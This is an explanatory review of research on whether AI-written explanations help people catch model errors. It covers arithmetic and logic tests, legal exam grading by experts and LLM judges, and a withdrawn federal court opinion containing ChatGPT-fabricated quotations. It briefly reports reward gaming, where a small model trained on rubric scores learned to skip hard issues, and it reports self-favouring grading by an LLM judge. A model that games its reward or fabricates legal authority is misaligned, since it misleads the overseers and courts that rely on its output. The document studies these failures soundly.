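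The judges saw no prose, a control text (the explanation of a different week), or the real explanation. Their average confidence on a five-point scale was 3.81 with no prose, 3.90 with the control text and 3.95 with the real explanation. Accuracy was 45.0%, 45.8% and 47.9% respectively, with no significant differences.

Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the presence of any text raised confidence, regardless of its content. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The rise with the control text was less than a tenth of a point and just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.051). The difference between the real and control texts was not significant either (*p* = 0.12), but this doesn't prove their effects were equal.

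Another of their experiments found a larger effect. The researchers corrupted the household's past consumption, making it too low in winter and too high in summer, and the program based its forecasts on the false data. The judges flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable without a prose explanation and 15% with one. The explanations correctly described how the program had reached its forecasts, but they made the judges less likely to notice a problem because they presented the strange inputs as if they made sense. The judges were language models, so people might react differently.

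### Logic questions that readers could partly check

The strongest evidence that explanations can help comes from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). University students answered questions from the American law school admission test after seeing answers from ChatGPT-5, which were right for six questions out of ten. Twenty students saw only the answers, and another twenty also saw ChatGPT's explanations. The explanations raised agreement with right answers from 62.5% to 89.2%, and the share of wrong answers that students replaced with the right one from 27.5% to 47.5%. Students with explanations scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for ChatGPT.

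The same researchers found no such benefit with visual puzzles, in which students had to find the missing panel in a grid of shapes. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle three times. Their accuracy was 37.0% without help, 49.8% after they saw a model's answer and 48.8% after they also saw an explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation. In another experiment, students who read a language model's explanations corrected 16.2% of its wrong answers, the lowest rate of any format, though the differences between formats were not significant.

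Cohen and colleagues suggest that written explanations suit verbal questions better than visual ones. A logic question also contains the whole argument it asks about, so a student can compare the explanation with the text line by line. The exam problems from India required knowledge that most participants lacked. However, the explanations for the puzzles were either written by an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, or given as a heatmap of the image, so the type of question may not be the only reason for the difference. Even on the logic questions, students with explanations left more than half of ChatGPT's errors uncorrected.

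## Reviewers who can check the reasoning: layout, length and correctness

School arithmetic and logic questions contain all the facts a reader needs, so most educated adults can check an explanation of them step by step. The form of the explanation could matter more to these readers than to people who cannot solve the problem. They might find a false step more easily when the layout is clear and the text is short.

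Some users look for false steps. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), eight of nine participants said they sometimes or often review the reasoning traces of models they use, though the researchers had recruited people who knew such models well.

Two experiments with planted errors came to different conclusions about whether more structure helps.

### Graphs, code and plain steps

In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) gave 125 American undergraduates solutions to grade-school word problems. One problem was to find the area in square feet of a bathroom 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long (5 × 10 = 50). Each student judged ten solutions and named the faulty step in any that seemed wrong. Nine of the ten had an error, each of a different kind, such as a wrong calculation, a missing step or a mistake in converting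 units.

The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of four formats:

- **Plain steps:** the solution as ordinary text.
- **Interactive steps:** the same kind of text, shown one step at a time.
- **Interactive code:** a short program in which each line calculates one quantity.
- **Interactive graph:** a diagram with a box for each quantity and arrows for the operations that connect them.

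A model first labelled the facts, formulas and calculations in each solution. The researchers produced all four formats from those labels, so the reasoning was nearly the same in each.

| Format | Correct verdicts | Faulty step located | Average time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Interactive steps | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
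| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

All three interactive formats were significantly better than plain steps on both measures of accuracy. The differences in time between pairs of formats were not significant. (The paper prints the same overall test result for verdicts, located steps and times, which looks like a copying error, but it also reports separate comparisons with plain steps.)

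The graph did best, but its lead over the other two interactive formats was not significant. All three showed the question next to the explanation, briefly summarised the question's numbers, and gave each quantity its own colour. Students located the faulty step 19 points more often with the graph than with plain steps, and 13 points more often with interactive steps than with plain steps. Most of the graph's advantage may therefore come from the shared aids rather than from drawing the reasoning as a diagram.

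The share of correct verdicts is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected every solution would have scored 90%, more than the average in any group. Students with plain steps gave 7.35 correct verdicts on average, so they accepted between 18% and 29% of the wrong solutions, depending on how often they accepted the correct one, even though the arithmetic was meant for children. Students with the graph accepted between 5% and 16% of the wrong solutions.

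Locating the faulty step is a better measure, because a student can't do it by rejecting every solution. But each student saw only one correct solution, so there were only about 31 judgments of correct solutions per format, which is too few to tell whether a format makes people reject sound reasoning.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, had GPT-5 solve problems in six formats and found that the plainest steps worked best. Their participants were 50 students at an American university. The problems involved school arithmetic, logic and symbols, or factual questions with source passages. The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, then planted a single error in some solutions.

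The formats were a direct reply, plain steps, several independently written solutions, a plan followed by its execution, a series of subproblems, and a general template applied to the problem. Each student searched for errors in solutions to one problem, shown in all six formats. About half of the solutions had an error. The last column shows which format students found most helpful overall; five students saw no difference.

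| Format | Noticed an error | Located it, if they named a step | False alarms on correct solutions | Most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct reply | 25 of 26 | 15 of 25 (60.0%) | 3 of 24 (12.5%) | 3 |
| Plain steps | 22 of 24 | 21 of 22 (95.5%) | 2 of 26 (7.7%) | 11 |
| Several solutions | 43 of 46 | 30 of 41 (73.2%) | 13 of 104 (12.5%) | 0 |
| Plan, then execution | 23 of 24 | 12 of 21 (57.1%) | 5 of 26 (19.2%) | 13 |
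| Ordered subproblems | 24 of 26 | 19 of 21 (90.5%) | 5 of 24 (20.8%) | 11 |
| Template | 26 of 27 | 12 of 23 (52.2%) | 4 of 23 (17.4%) | 7 |

Students noticed 92–96% of the errors in every format. Repeating the same problem may have made this easy, because a student who had just read a correct solution could see that the next one disagreed with it. A reviewer who gets only one explanation can't make that comparison.

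The formats differed much more in whether students could locate the error. Students who named a step chose the wrong one in nine of 21 cases with plans and in one of 22 with plain steps. Taken alone, that difference is unlikely to be chance (*p* ≈ 0.004), but adjusting for the 15 possible pairs of formats raises the value to about 0.06. The data can't distinguish plain steps (one wrong choice) from ordered subproblems (two). Plain steps and plans differed by only three judgments in false alarms.

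Lim and colleagues conclude that the formats people prefer are not the ones that help them most. The preference is slight, with 13 votes for plans and 11 for plain steps. Students were partly right about what helped them. When asked which format made errors easiest to detect, 16 chose plain steps and 9 chose subproblems. For locating errors, 13 chose subproblems and 10 chose plain steps.

The planted errors may not have been equally clear in every format. Students who located an error also had to say what kind it was. None of the 12 who located one with plans chose the kind the researchers had assigned, compared with 10 of 21 with plain steps. A wrong number in a plan may also reappear when the model carries the plan out, and a student who marked the later appearance would have found the mistake but received no credit for locating it.

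The mix of tasks also differed between formats. On the factual questions, the researchers planted errors only in subproblems and templates, because errors in the other formats would have required changing the source passages. The figures for subproblems therefore include factual questions, while those for plain steps and plans do not.

### How far the two experiments conflict

Both experiments tested plain steps, and some of Lim and colleagues' participants saw problems from the same collection of school arithmetic that Zhou and colleagues used. Only Zhou and colleagues tested a graph and controls for stepping through a solution, and only Lim and colleagues tested a format with a plan.

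The plain formats also differed somewhat between the two experiments. In the first, the solutions had between four and seven steps, and the plain version was continuous text. In the second, the interface divided every solution into numbered steps, about four on average, so a student could point to a step without first working out where it began. Separating the steps may provide much of the benefit of structure, and the second experiment's plain format already did this.

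The experiments also differed in what they changed. Zhou and colleagues displayed one solution in four ways, adding a summary of the question. Lim and colleagues used a different prompt for each format, so GPT-5 wrote a new solution each time. They acknowledge that length, wording and level of detail varied along with structure.

What each structure adds may explain the rest. In the bathroom problem, a plan might read "convert the width and length to feet, then multiply". That plan is correct, but it doesn't help a reader who needs to know whether 10 six-inch tiles make 5 feet or 6, and it gives them one more thing to check. A colour that links the 5 feet in the solution to the 10 tiles in the question shows the reader where to look. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither experiment tested it directly.

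The share of faulty explanations matters when applying either result. Suppose a model writes 100 explanations and ten are faulty. Reviewers who behaved like the students in the second experiment would flag about ten faulty explanations and 17 sound ones when reading plans, compared with about nine faulty and seven sound ones when reading plain steps. Reviewers who often find they have flagged sound reasoning may start to ignore their own doubts. These estimates are based on only a few false alarms, but an experiment in which 90% of the solutions are wrong can't reveal this problem.

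### Full traces and summaries on law school questions

Planted errors show what readers can find when told to look. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people to solve problems with a model's help. The 559 participants, all in the United States, answered ten questions in the style of the American law school admission test. One question quotes Voltaire's remark that "common sense is not so common" and asks which of five statements is most like it. The best match is that jumbo shrimp may not be very big, because both deny that something has the quality in its name.

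Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once for each question and could ask it anything else. Its answers were right for five of the ten questions. One group saw only the answer, another saw a full reasoning trace and then had to press a button to see the answer, and a third saw a summary of the reasoning together with the answer.

| | Answer only | Full trace | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
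| Average score, out of 10 | 6.18 | 5.46 | 6.11 |
| Participants' estimate of their own score | 7.92 | 7.91 | 8.07 |
| Overestimation | 1.74 | 2.44 | 1.96 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.80 | 3.83 |

People who saw full traces scored significantly lower than people who saw summaries or only the answer. The summary group scored about as well as the answer-only group but trusted the AI more. All three groups did better than the chatbot alone.

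The three groups' estimates of their scores did not differ significantly, and the answer-only and full-trace groups' estimates were almost identical. The full-trace group overestimated more because it scored lower and did not notice. Fernandes and colleagues argue that traces make the exchange more appealing, and that people mistake this appeal for evidence of their own ability. The appeal may explain why some people overestimated more than others, but the traces did not make people think they had done better.

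The full-trace group may have done worse because the traces were long, because a weaker model wrote them, or because that model also answered the follow-up questions. GPT-5 does not reveal its full traces, so the researchers took them from gpt-oss-20b, a much smaller open-weight model, and used GPT-5 for the other two groups. They chose questions on which the two models scored equally, but models with equal scores can still differ in the quality of their reasons, as happened on the Spanish residency exam.

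The button is another difference between the groups. The researchers expected it to encourage people to think before seeing the answer, which should have helped the full-trace group. It could also have hurt those who never pressed it and misread the trace.

The comparison between summaries and bare answers is cleaner because both came from GPT-5. The summary group scored 0.07 points lower, with a margin of error of about 0.3. Any benefit from the summaries is unlikely to exceed a quarter of a question out of ten.

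Participants' descriptions of how they worked suggest one reason, which is that readers who can check the reasoning may still choose not to. About 35% of the full-trace group and 28% of the summary group mainly took the model's answers as given. Only 21% and 29%, respectively, worked out their own answer and compared it with the model's. Another 10% of the full-trace group found the traces a burden, and one participant asked the model to "dumb it down".

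### Short reasons for every option

Cohen and colleagues, by contrast, found that ChatGPT's explanations helped students a great deal on the same kind of exam. Besides the students who saw its answers with or without explanations, the experiment had two other groups:

| What came with ChatGPT's answer | Agreed when it was right | Corrected it when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
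| ChatGPT's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation based on an exam guide | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| ChatGPT's probability for each option | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy by 24 percentage points. About 16 of those points came from students accepting right answers more often, and 8 from correcting wrong ones. Each group had only 20 students, but chance alone can't easily explain the gap between this gain and the near-zero effect of summaries in the larger study.

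The explanations differed in content. Cohen and colleagues asked ChatGPT for one or two sentences on each of the four options, describing what the option says and how it relates to the argument. When ChatGPT chose the wrong option, its explanation still described the right one, so a student could compare the two. In this respect, ChatGPT's explanations resemble the arguments for and against an answer that helped some readers who couldn't solve the problem. A summary of a reasoning trace may instead concentrate on how the model reached its own answer.

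Brevity and coverage of the options can't be the whole reason, because the explanations based on the exam guide were just as short and raised accuracy by only seven points. Experts wrote the guide's reasons for the right options, but the guide had none for the wrong options, so researchers in an earlier study wrote those to match in tone and length. ChatGPT described every option itself, and its description of a wrong option might have revealed more of that option's weakness.

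The two groups' baseline scores also differed widely. When shown only the answer, the students scored 48.5% with a model that was right 60% of the time, and the participants in the larger study scored about 62% with a model that was right 50% of the time. The students were ignoring a lot of good advice, so an explanation that persuaded them to accept more of it could raise their scores considerably, while people who already use the model's answers well have less to gain.

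The probabilities did not help, because ChatGPT often gave its chosen option a very high probability whether or not that option was correct. On the visual puzzles, the probabilities came from a different model and varied more. Students who saw them corrected 37.5% of the model's errors, compared with 16.2% for students who read a language model's explanations. Each group had its own set of puzzles, which may account for some of the gap. Still, a reliable indication of which answers to check could help a reviewer more than fluent explanations supporting every answer.

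### Flawed reasons for the same answer

*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) varied only the correctness of the reasons and kept the answer the same, which none of the experiments above did. In the study, 68 people each judged six answers to factual questions. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the model's answer was no in both versions. The sound explanation placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic. The flawed explanation first placed it in California, then said that it is on the Atlantic.

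People rated their trust in the information at 4.09 out of 5 with a sound explanation and 3.81 with a flawed one. They accepted 94% of the answers with sound explanations and 86% of those with flawed ones. Both differences were significant, so these readers responded to false reasoning, whereas the radiologists' adherence to GPT-4 changed little with the correctness of its explanations. The error about Miami is much easier to notice than a false step about a scan, because most people know where Miami is and the flawed explanation contradicts itself.

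In a case like Miami, the answer is right, so a lower acceptance rate is not an improvement. The ideal reviewer would accept the answer and reject the reason, but participants could only accept or reject the answer. The experiment shows that a visible flaw makes readers warier, but not that they would catch a wrong answer with a flawed explanation, let alone a wrong answer with a consistent one.

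A sentence about the model's confidence affected acceptance and trust at least as much as the flaw did. Sun and colleagues ended some explanations by saying the model was sure of its reasoning and others by saying it was not, regardless of whether the reasoning was sound. Acceptance was 96% with the confident sentence and 84% with the hesitant one, a gap of 12 points, compared with eight points between correct and flawed explanations. Trust in the information differed by 0.39 points with confidence and 0.28 with correctness. A weak model can write "I am confident in my reasoning" as easily as a strong one, so developers should remove such statements unless tests show that they track accuracy.

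Some participants saw the explanation at once, some after a short delay, and some only when they pressed a button. This made no significant difference, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest effect. It varied the timing of the explanation, not its layout, so the result doesn't conflict with the benefit of interactive formats in arithmetic. When asked what would help, several participants wanted separate steps so they could see where the wrong information came in.

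### When structure helps a reviewer find a weak model's mistake

Structure is most likely to help when the reviewer can compare each step with something reliable. In the arithmetic experiments, that was the question. Lim and colleagues planted two kinds of error: wrong calculations, and premises that contradicted the question or an earlier step. A careful reader could find either kind without outside knowledge.

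Llama-3.1-8B, a weak model, often made this kind of mistake in medical calculations, taking the wrong value from the patient's notes even when it had the right formula and a program to do the arithmetic. A display that puts each value next to the line it came from should make such errors easier to find, for the same reason that colours and a summary probably helped the students. No one has tested this with clinicians, who would have to search notes much longer than a word problem.

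Other mistakes would be hard to spot in any layout. The sodium correction with the wrong coefficient used the right values and had no arithmetic errors. A graph would show how the model combined the numbers, but only a reviewer who knew the formula, or looked it up, would see that the combination was wrong. For such errors, a link to the formula in a trusted reference would help reviewers more than a different layout.

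Who prepares the material beside the explanation also matters. Zhou and colleagues planted errors in the solution steps, which students could check against the question's numbers in the summary. If a weak model misreads a patient's potassium as 5.3 instead of 3.5 and writes the explanation and the summary, 5.3 will appear in both. The matching colours would make the error look like a confirmed fact. A program that copied the relevant lines directly from the record would avoid this if it found the right ones.

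A layout should add as little new text as possible. Splitting an explanation into short steps gives the reviewer smaller claims to check, whereas a plan or a general template adds claims that can be true even when the calculation is wrong. Reasons for rejecting the other options are worth adding if they describe those options accurately, because they give the reviewer an alternative to consider. Their accuracy depends on the model's knowledge. The smallest model often rejected options for wrong reasons on the Spanish exam.

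Finally, the reviewer has to do the checking. Fernandes and colleagues suggest asking people for a tentative answer while the model is still working, before they see its reasoning. They did not test this in their experiment, and the people who already worked that way may have been more careful. But a reviewer who has written down an answer can compare it with the model's, even when the model's explanation is internally consistent.

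## Legal analysis with the right headings and the wrong reasoning

Law schools teach a standard layout for legal explanations, so lawyers rarely have to choose one. American students learn it as IRAC: issue (the legal question), rule, application, conclusion. The application tests the facts against each condition of the rule. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of how people and models grade legal writing, describes a similar form that German students use. IRAC is also increasingly common in prompts and tests for legal AI, according to *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026).

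An invented case shows how a memo can follow this form and still fail. Suppose a statute makes a dog's owner liable for any bite unless the victim provoked the dog or was trespassing. A postman with a parcel reads a sign saying "Beware of the dog", walks through the open gate, and the dog bites him. A model writes:

- Issue: Is the owner liable to the postman for the bite?
- Rule: An owner is liable for a dog bite unless the victim provoked the dog or was trespassing.
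- Application: The owner put up a clear warning. The postman read it and still chose to enter. He therefore accepted the risk of a bite.
- Conclusion: The owner is not liable.

The memo states the rule and the facts correctly. But accepting a risk is neither provocation nor trespass, so the application doesn't address the conditions in the rule. A postman delivering a parcel is not trespassing, and nothing suggests that he provoked the dog, so the owner is liable. If he had kicked the dog on his way in, the memo's conclusion would have been right, but its reasoning would still have been wrong.

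Graders can mark the form and the reasoning separately. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), graders of an exam for Indian Supreme Court advocates had one criterion for a clear flow from issue to conclusion and another for the accuracy of the law and reasoning. A program can also score some of the form without considering the legal question. Cai, Dai and colleagues' *LexReward* (2026) uses one that rates the style of a Chinese legal text by comparing its vocabulary and sentence lengths with those of real judgments. It identified the better style 79% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

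### Three models sit a Polish exam

Poland's National Board of Appeal decides disputes over public contracts. Candidates for the board take a multiple-choice test on the law and then have two hours to write a judgment in a practice case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, gave this exam, with the same time limits, to GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a Polish open-weight model with 11 billion parameters. Each model could search a collection of past rulings and commentary on the procurement statute. The official examiners graded the results.

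On the multiple-choice test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik 70%. Claude hit a rate limit and submitted only 30 of the 50 answers, 20 of them right. The examiners had expected more than 90%, since a person with the statutes at hand should find nearly every answer. Searching had raised GPT-4.1's score by about ten points on earlier exams but by only two on this one.

The written case concerned a bidder whose offer the contracting authority had rejected because a document was incomplete. According to the official solution, the bidder wins because the authority should first have asked for the missing material under Article 107(2) of the procurement law. Passing required 50 points out of 100 and no fundamental errors, and all three models failed both requirements. Karp and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade the judgments using the scoring criteria and the official solution. In each cell below, the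 examiners' grade comes first and GPT-4o's second.

| Criterion (maximum points) | GPT-4.1 | Claude 4 Sonnet | Bielik |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction of the judgment (20) | 18 / 15 | 10 / 18 | 1 / 15 |
| Legal provisions (30) | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 | 0 / 28 |
| Analysis of the facts (30) | 5 / 27 | 8 / 27 | 4 / 25 |
| Logic (10) | 7 / 10 | 5 / 9 | 0 / 9 |
| Language (10) | 7 / 8 | 7 / 8 | 3 / 8 |
| Total (100) | 37 / 88 | 30 / 90 | 8 / 85 |

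The examiners gave GPT-4.1 nearly full marks for construction and none for its use of the law. It repeated provisions already quoted in the case, added rulings that had little relevance, and "invented a problem not present in the case". Claude's ruling was largely correct, but it cited articles that do not exist and misjudged deadlines and costs. Bielik dated its judgment earlier than the appeal it was deciding. The examiners admitted that the texts had looked legally sound at first glance.

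GPT-4o separated the best and worst judgments by only five points, compared with the examiners' 29, and it put Claude ahead of GPT-4.1. It suggested clearer section labels for GPT-4.1's judgment and marked its construction more harshly than the examiners did. It identified that Bielik had relied on Article 107(3), which forbids adding documents in some cases, instead of 107(2). The examiners thought Bielik had misidentified the core legal issue, but GPT-4o called the mistake a "minor discrepancy" and took off two points. It underestimated how much the error mattered, even with the official solution in its prompt.

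The comparison has some weaknesses, but they come nowhere near explaining a gap of 51 to 77 points. The examiners knew that models had written the judgments. The researchers had planned a blind test but couldn't run one because the exam questions legally had to stay secret until the recruitment results came out. There was only one judgment per model, and GPT-4o graded no human candidate's work, so it might have rated a good judgment higher still. For the ten points labelled "logic" in the table, GPT-4o was told to grade the wording of the ruling. The paper is also inconsistent about whether Claude's judgment named too many judges or too few.

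Some of the faults may be due to the search system, which picked out rulings with similar vocabulary even when they dealt with different legal problems. The models were good at finding facts. On 101 real cases, GPT-4.1 extracted details such as filing dates and fees with about 98% accuracy. But as with the medical calculations, a model could have the right material and still fail to apply it correctly.

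### Turning a court's judgment into a grading rubric

An overall grade doesn't show where an analysis went wrong. Lee, On and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built more detailed rubrics from 24,406 Korean civil and administrative judgments. In one case, the beneficiaries of a life insurance policy sue the insurer for payment. The method has three steps:

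1. A language model extracts the facts from the court's judgment. These facts and the claim become the question.
2. The model arranges the legal issues in a tree. At the top is the claim for payment. Below it is whether the policy covers the death, and below that are the conditions for cover: the death must result from an accident that was sudden, fortuitous and external. Each issue comes with a party's argument and the court's conclusion.
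3. A model judge checks, issue by issue, whether an answer raises the issue (coverage) and reaches the court's conclusion on it (correctness).

An answer can earn up to 10 points. It earns 5 for the right final order, and each of the *N* issues below the top is worth 2/*N* points for coverage and 3/*N* for correctness.

Suppose an answer to the insurance case addresses all four lower issues but wrongly concludes that the cause of death was external. It then wrongly concludes that the policy covers the death, and orders the insurer to pay, although the court dismissed the claim. It gets 2 points for issue coverage, 1.5 for its two correct conclusions and none for the order, a total of 3.5. An answer that consists only of the guess "dismissed" gets 5. The total is therefore a poor measure of reasoning, and the separate scores are more informative.

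GPT-4.1 had the highest average total score of twelve models, 5.71, ahead of reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the insurance case, o3 misread the evidence, relying on a paramedic's report to conclude wrongly that the policyholder had choked. A much smaller model, EXAONE-3.5-7.8B, never listed the three conditions, so it could not analyse them.

Leaving out a sub-issue made the model more likely to get the issue above it wrong, and reaching a wrong conclusion on the sub-issue did more damage. This may explain why the small model Gemma-3-4B covered fewer issues after Lee and colleagues trained it with the rubric score as its reward, even though its final orders and conclusions became more accurate. Raising an issue never directly lowers the score, so the model had probably learned to avoid difficult issues that might lead it to the wrong order. Giving it relevant statutes and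 precedents instead improved both coverage and correctness.

### General, legal and reasoning models

*Benchmarking Multi-Step Legal Reasoning* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) measures how coherent an analysis looks separately from how well it matches an expert's. It uses 1,389 Chinese decisions on insider trading. Legal experts designed an IRAC template that breaks each decision into about 43 items, such as when the inside information arose and how much the trader gained. One score is the share of these items that a model's analysis matches. The other is DeepSeek-R1's grade for logical coherence, converted to a 100-point scale.

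| Model | Expert items matched | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.1% | 68.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 65.7% | 80.0 |
| *Average of 8 general models* | 58.1% | 60.5 |
| Lawyer-LLM | 45.9% | 27.7 |
| CleverLaw | 41.9% | 40.2 |
| *Average of 4 legal models* | 41.7% | 28.7 |
| o1-mini | 72.5% | 69.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 65.8% | 94.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 65.7% | 93.7 |
| o3-mini | 63.6% | 82.9 |
| *Average of 7 reasoning models* | 58.6% | 72.7 |

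On average, the reasoning models agreed with the experts no more than the general models did, but they scored 12 points higher on coherence. The two DeepSeek models are the cleanest comparison because both started from the same base model. R1, which was trained to reason at length, scored 15 points higher on coherence than the other model but about the same on agreement with the experts.

DeepSeek-R1 gave its own answers the highest coherence score in the study. Legal experts agreed with 88% of its grades in a sample of 380 answers, but it had written only 20 of those answers. The expert items also measure more than reasoning, because many are facts that a model only has to copy from the case.

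The models with extra legal training did worst. They were small, but three general models of seven to nine billion parameters matched 51% of the items on average, so size alone doesn't explain their poor results.

Telling the models which steps to follow had mixed effects. All the legal models and GPT-4o improved, but DeepSeek-R1's coherence fell by 32 points and its match with the experts' items fell by 7. Legal experts who read such answers found misapplied provisions and made-up analysis under the prescribed steps. A fixed format also lowered some models' scores in mathematics, but the format in the legal test was the one the experts themselves use to analyse these cases.

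### Freedom of expression cases

The European Court of Human Rights uses a four-step test to decide whether a state has violated freedom of expression. The court asks whether the state interfered with that freedom, and whether the interference was lawful, had a legitimate aim, and was necessary in a democratic society. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues had GPT-5.4 analyse recent cases and predict the rulings. Three senior law students compared its analyses of 22 cases with the court's own.

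GPT-5.4 included 96% of the steps even when the prompt didn't mention them, and nearly all of them when the prompt included an expert's description of the test. The description also raised the students' average rating for thoroughness from 3.95 to 4.45 out of 5. But it did not improve the predictions, which were right in 77% of cases with the description and 82% without it, a difference of one case. The court had found a violation in 77% of the cases, so always predicting "violation" would have been as accurate as GPT-5.4 was with the description.

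The ratings for thoroughness had a correlation of only 0.08 with whether the prediction was right. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most ratings were 4 or 5, which leaves little variation, and only about five of the cases had no violation.

Raina and colleagues conclude that the analyses were complete in structure but shallow in substance. They support this mostly with a close reading of examples, since an average score of over 4 out of 5 hardly suggests shallowness. In *Tergek v Türkiye*, a prison had withheld printouts and photocopies sent to a prisoner. GPT-5.4 wrote that the evidence strongly suggested the interference was unlawful. That would have settled the case as a violation, but the model continued through the remaining steps as if the question were still open. On necessity, the court was persuaded that staff can't reasonably check large numbers of loose photocopies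 for hidden messages, a practical point the model missed. Its mistake about lawfulness is more excusable, because the court relied on the parties' agreement on that point, which the model had not seen.

### Results for 2026 models on German exam cases

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) compared twelve models, including three of the strongest from spring 2026, on 581 published German law exam cases and 15 new ones. In a German solution, the writer names a legal norm, defines its conditions, tests the facts against each one and states the result. GPT-5.4-mini graded the solutions out of 100 against a reference solution, with 50 as the pass mark. People, mostly law students, also solved the new cases, with two hours for each.

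| Who wrote the solution | Published cases: score (passed) | New cases: score (passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 61.8 (83%) | 68.3 (93%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 60.4 (78%) | 66.6 (100%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.7 (76%) | 69.3 (93%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51.5 (50%) | 58.9 (73%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 50.1 (45%) | 56.1 (67%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 39.8 (13%) | 42.4 (27%) |
| Llama-4 | 36.1 (4%) | 37.8 (20%) |
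| People without AI | – | 50.0 (52%) |
| People with AI | – | 65.7 (88%) |

Stronger models do seem to write better legal reasoning, not just reasoning that looks more complete. Ninety of the 100 points were for the parts of the analysis, and leaving out the points for language and presentation did not change the models' ranking.

The weaker, open-weight models often wrote well-formed solutions based on the wrong legal norms. The strongest models more often wrote over 2,000 words but earned at most half marks for applying the law to the facts and for exploring the difficult points. About 1,800 of some 7,000 solutions to the published cases had one of these faults, and 119 had both. A reviewer who knows the relevant statute can spot the wrong norm fairly quickly, but has to read a long solution closely to notice that it never deals with the hard question.

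Unlike in the medical studies, few answers reached the right result with a flawed application of the law. A German exam case usually involves a chain of norms, so it is harder to get right by luck than a question with four options. But the same judge graded both the result and the application, so it may have graded the reasoning more leniently when the result was correct.

The judge is the main reason for caution. Nagl and colleagues had reviewers grade 45 of the solutions without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-5.4-mini's grades correlated well with the reviewers' average for solutions by people (0.76), but less well for solutions by models (0.64). Nagl and colleagues also tested whether it could replace a reviewer, with the grades of the expert who had set each case as the standard. It did as well as three of the five reviewers on solutions by people, but it matched none of them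 on solutions by models, which are the ones it had to rank. Five other judges ranked the twelve models in nearly the same order, but judges can share a bias. In the human rights study, three model judges agreed with one another much more than with the law students.

### What expert graders disagree about

Experts agree most when the question is narrow. Two groups of Korean lawyers used the issue-tree rubrics to check whether 44 answers covered each issue and reached the court's conclusion. Their agreement on the scores was 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. In the human rights study, the students gave the same answer 97% of the time when asked whether a step was present. The better model judges had lower agreement with the Korean lawyers, at 0.62–0.74. These judges were too lenient and often accepted a similar legal concept in place of the right one.

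Graders disagree much more about how good an analysis is. For each German solution, the highest and lowest of the three blind grades were 23.9 points apart on average, enough to turn a clear pass into a fail. In a study Nagl describes, 15 or 16 graders marked each of 15 German exam scripts using a model solution but no points scheme. The highest and lowest grades for a script were 6.47 points apart on average, on an 18-point scale. In a 1968 study of 17 American law professors, a single professor's grades had a reliability of only 0.58, while the average of all 17 reached 0.96. Another panel could therefore have given quite different scores than the Polish examiners did, although it would very likely also have given zeros for legal provisions.

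Human graders are not immune to form either. Their grades rise with length, legal jargon and legible handwriting, according to research that Nagl cites.

Some disagreement is legitimate because a legal question can have more than one defensible answer. German examination law forbids marking a defensible, well-argued solution as wrong just because it differs from the model solution. It also forbids penalising a mistake a second time in the steps that follow from it. Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader on either point. The issue-tree score would do badly on the second point, because in the insurance case an answer loses 6.5 of the 10 points for one wrong conclusion about the cause of death.

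## Court filings and orders whose faulty AI-written reasoning passed review

The graders of the Polish and German legal exams were looking for faults. In court, the reviewers are busier: the lawyers who sign briefs, the judges who sign orders, and the clerks and paralegals who check citations for them. Court records and official letters document several cases in which these reviewers let faulty AI-assisted text through or never looked at it.

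### Two federal court orders from the summer of 2025

CorMedix, a drug company, asked a federal court in New Jersey to dismiss a lawsuit by its shareholders. Judge Julien Neals refused in an opinion dated 30 June 2025. Three weeks later, the company's lawyers wrote to him about a series of errors, described in ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*. The opinion said that courts had denied motions to dismiss in three cases where they had granted them. It also attributed numerous quotations to decisions that did not contain them. Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the committee that oversees the federal courts, also pointed to two statements that the opinion falsely attributed to the company, including one that it had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing".

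The reversed outcomes matter most to the reasoning. Citing another court's refusal to dismiss a similar lawsuit supports refusing again, but if that court actually dismissed the lawsuit, the citation may help the company instead.

Neals (2025) explained that an intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the rules of both his chambers and the intern's law school. His staff normally put every draft through several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but this draft went onto the docket (the court's record of the case) before any of that review. Neals withdrew it the day after he received the company's letter. He also put his ban on generative AI, which had been only oral, into writing. In August he issued a new opinion that again denied the motion. Grassley complained that the new opinion did not mention the withdrawn one, but Neals quoted a footnote that mentions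 it without listing the errors.

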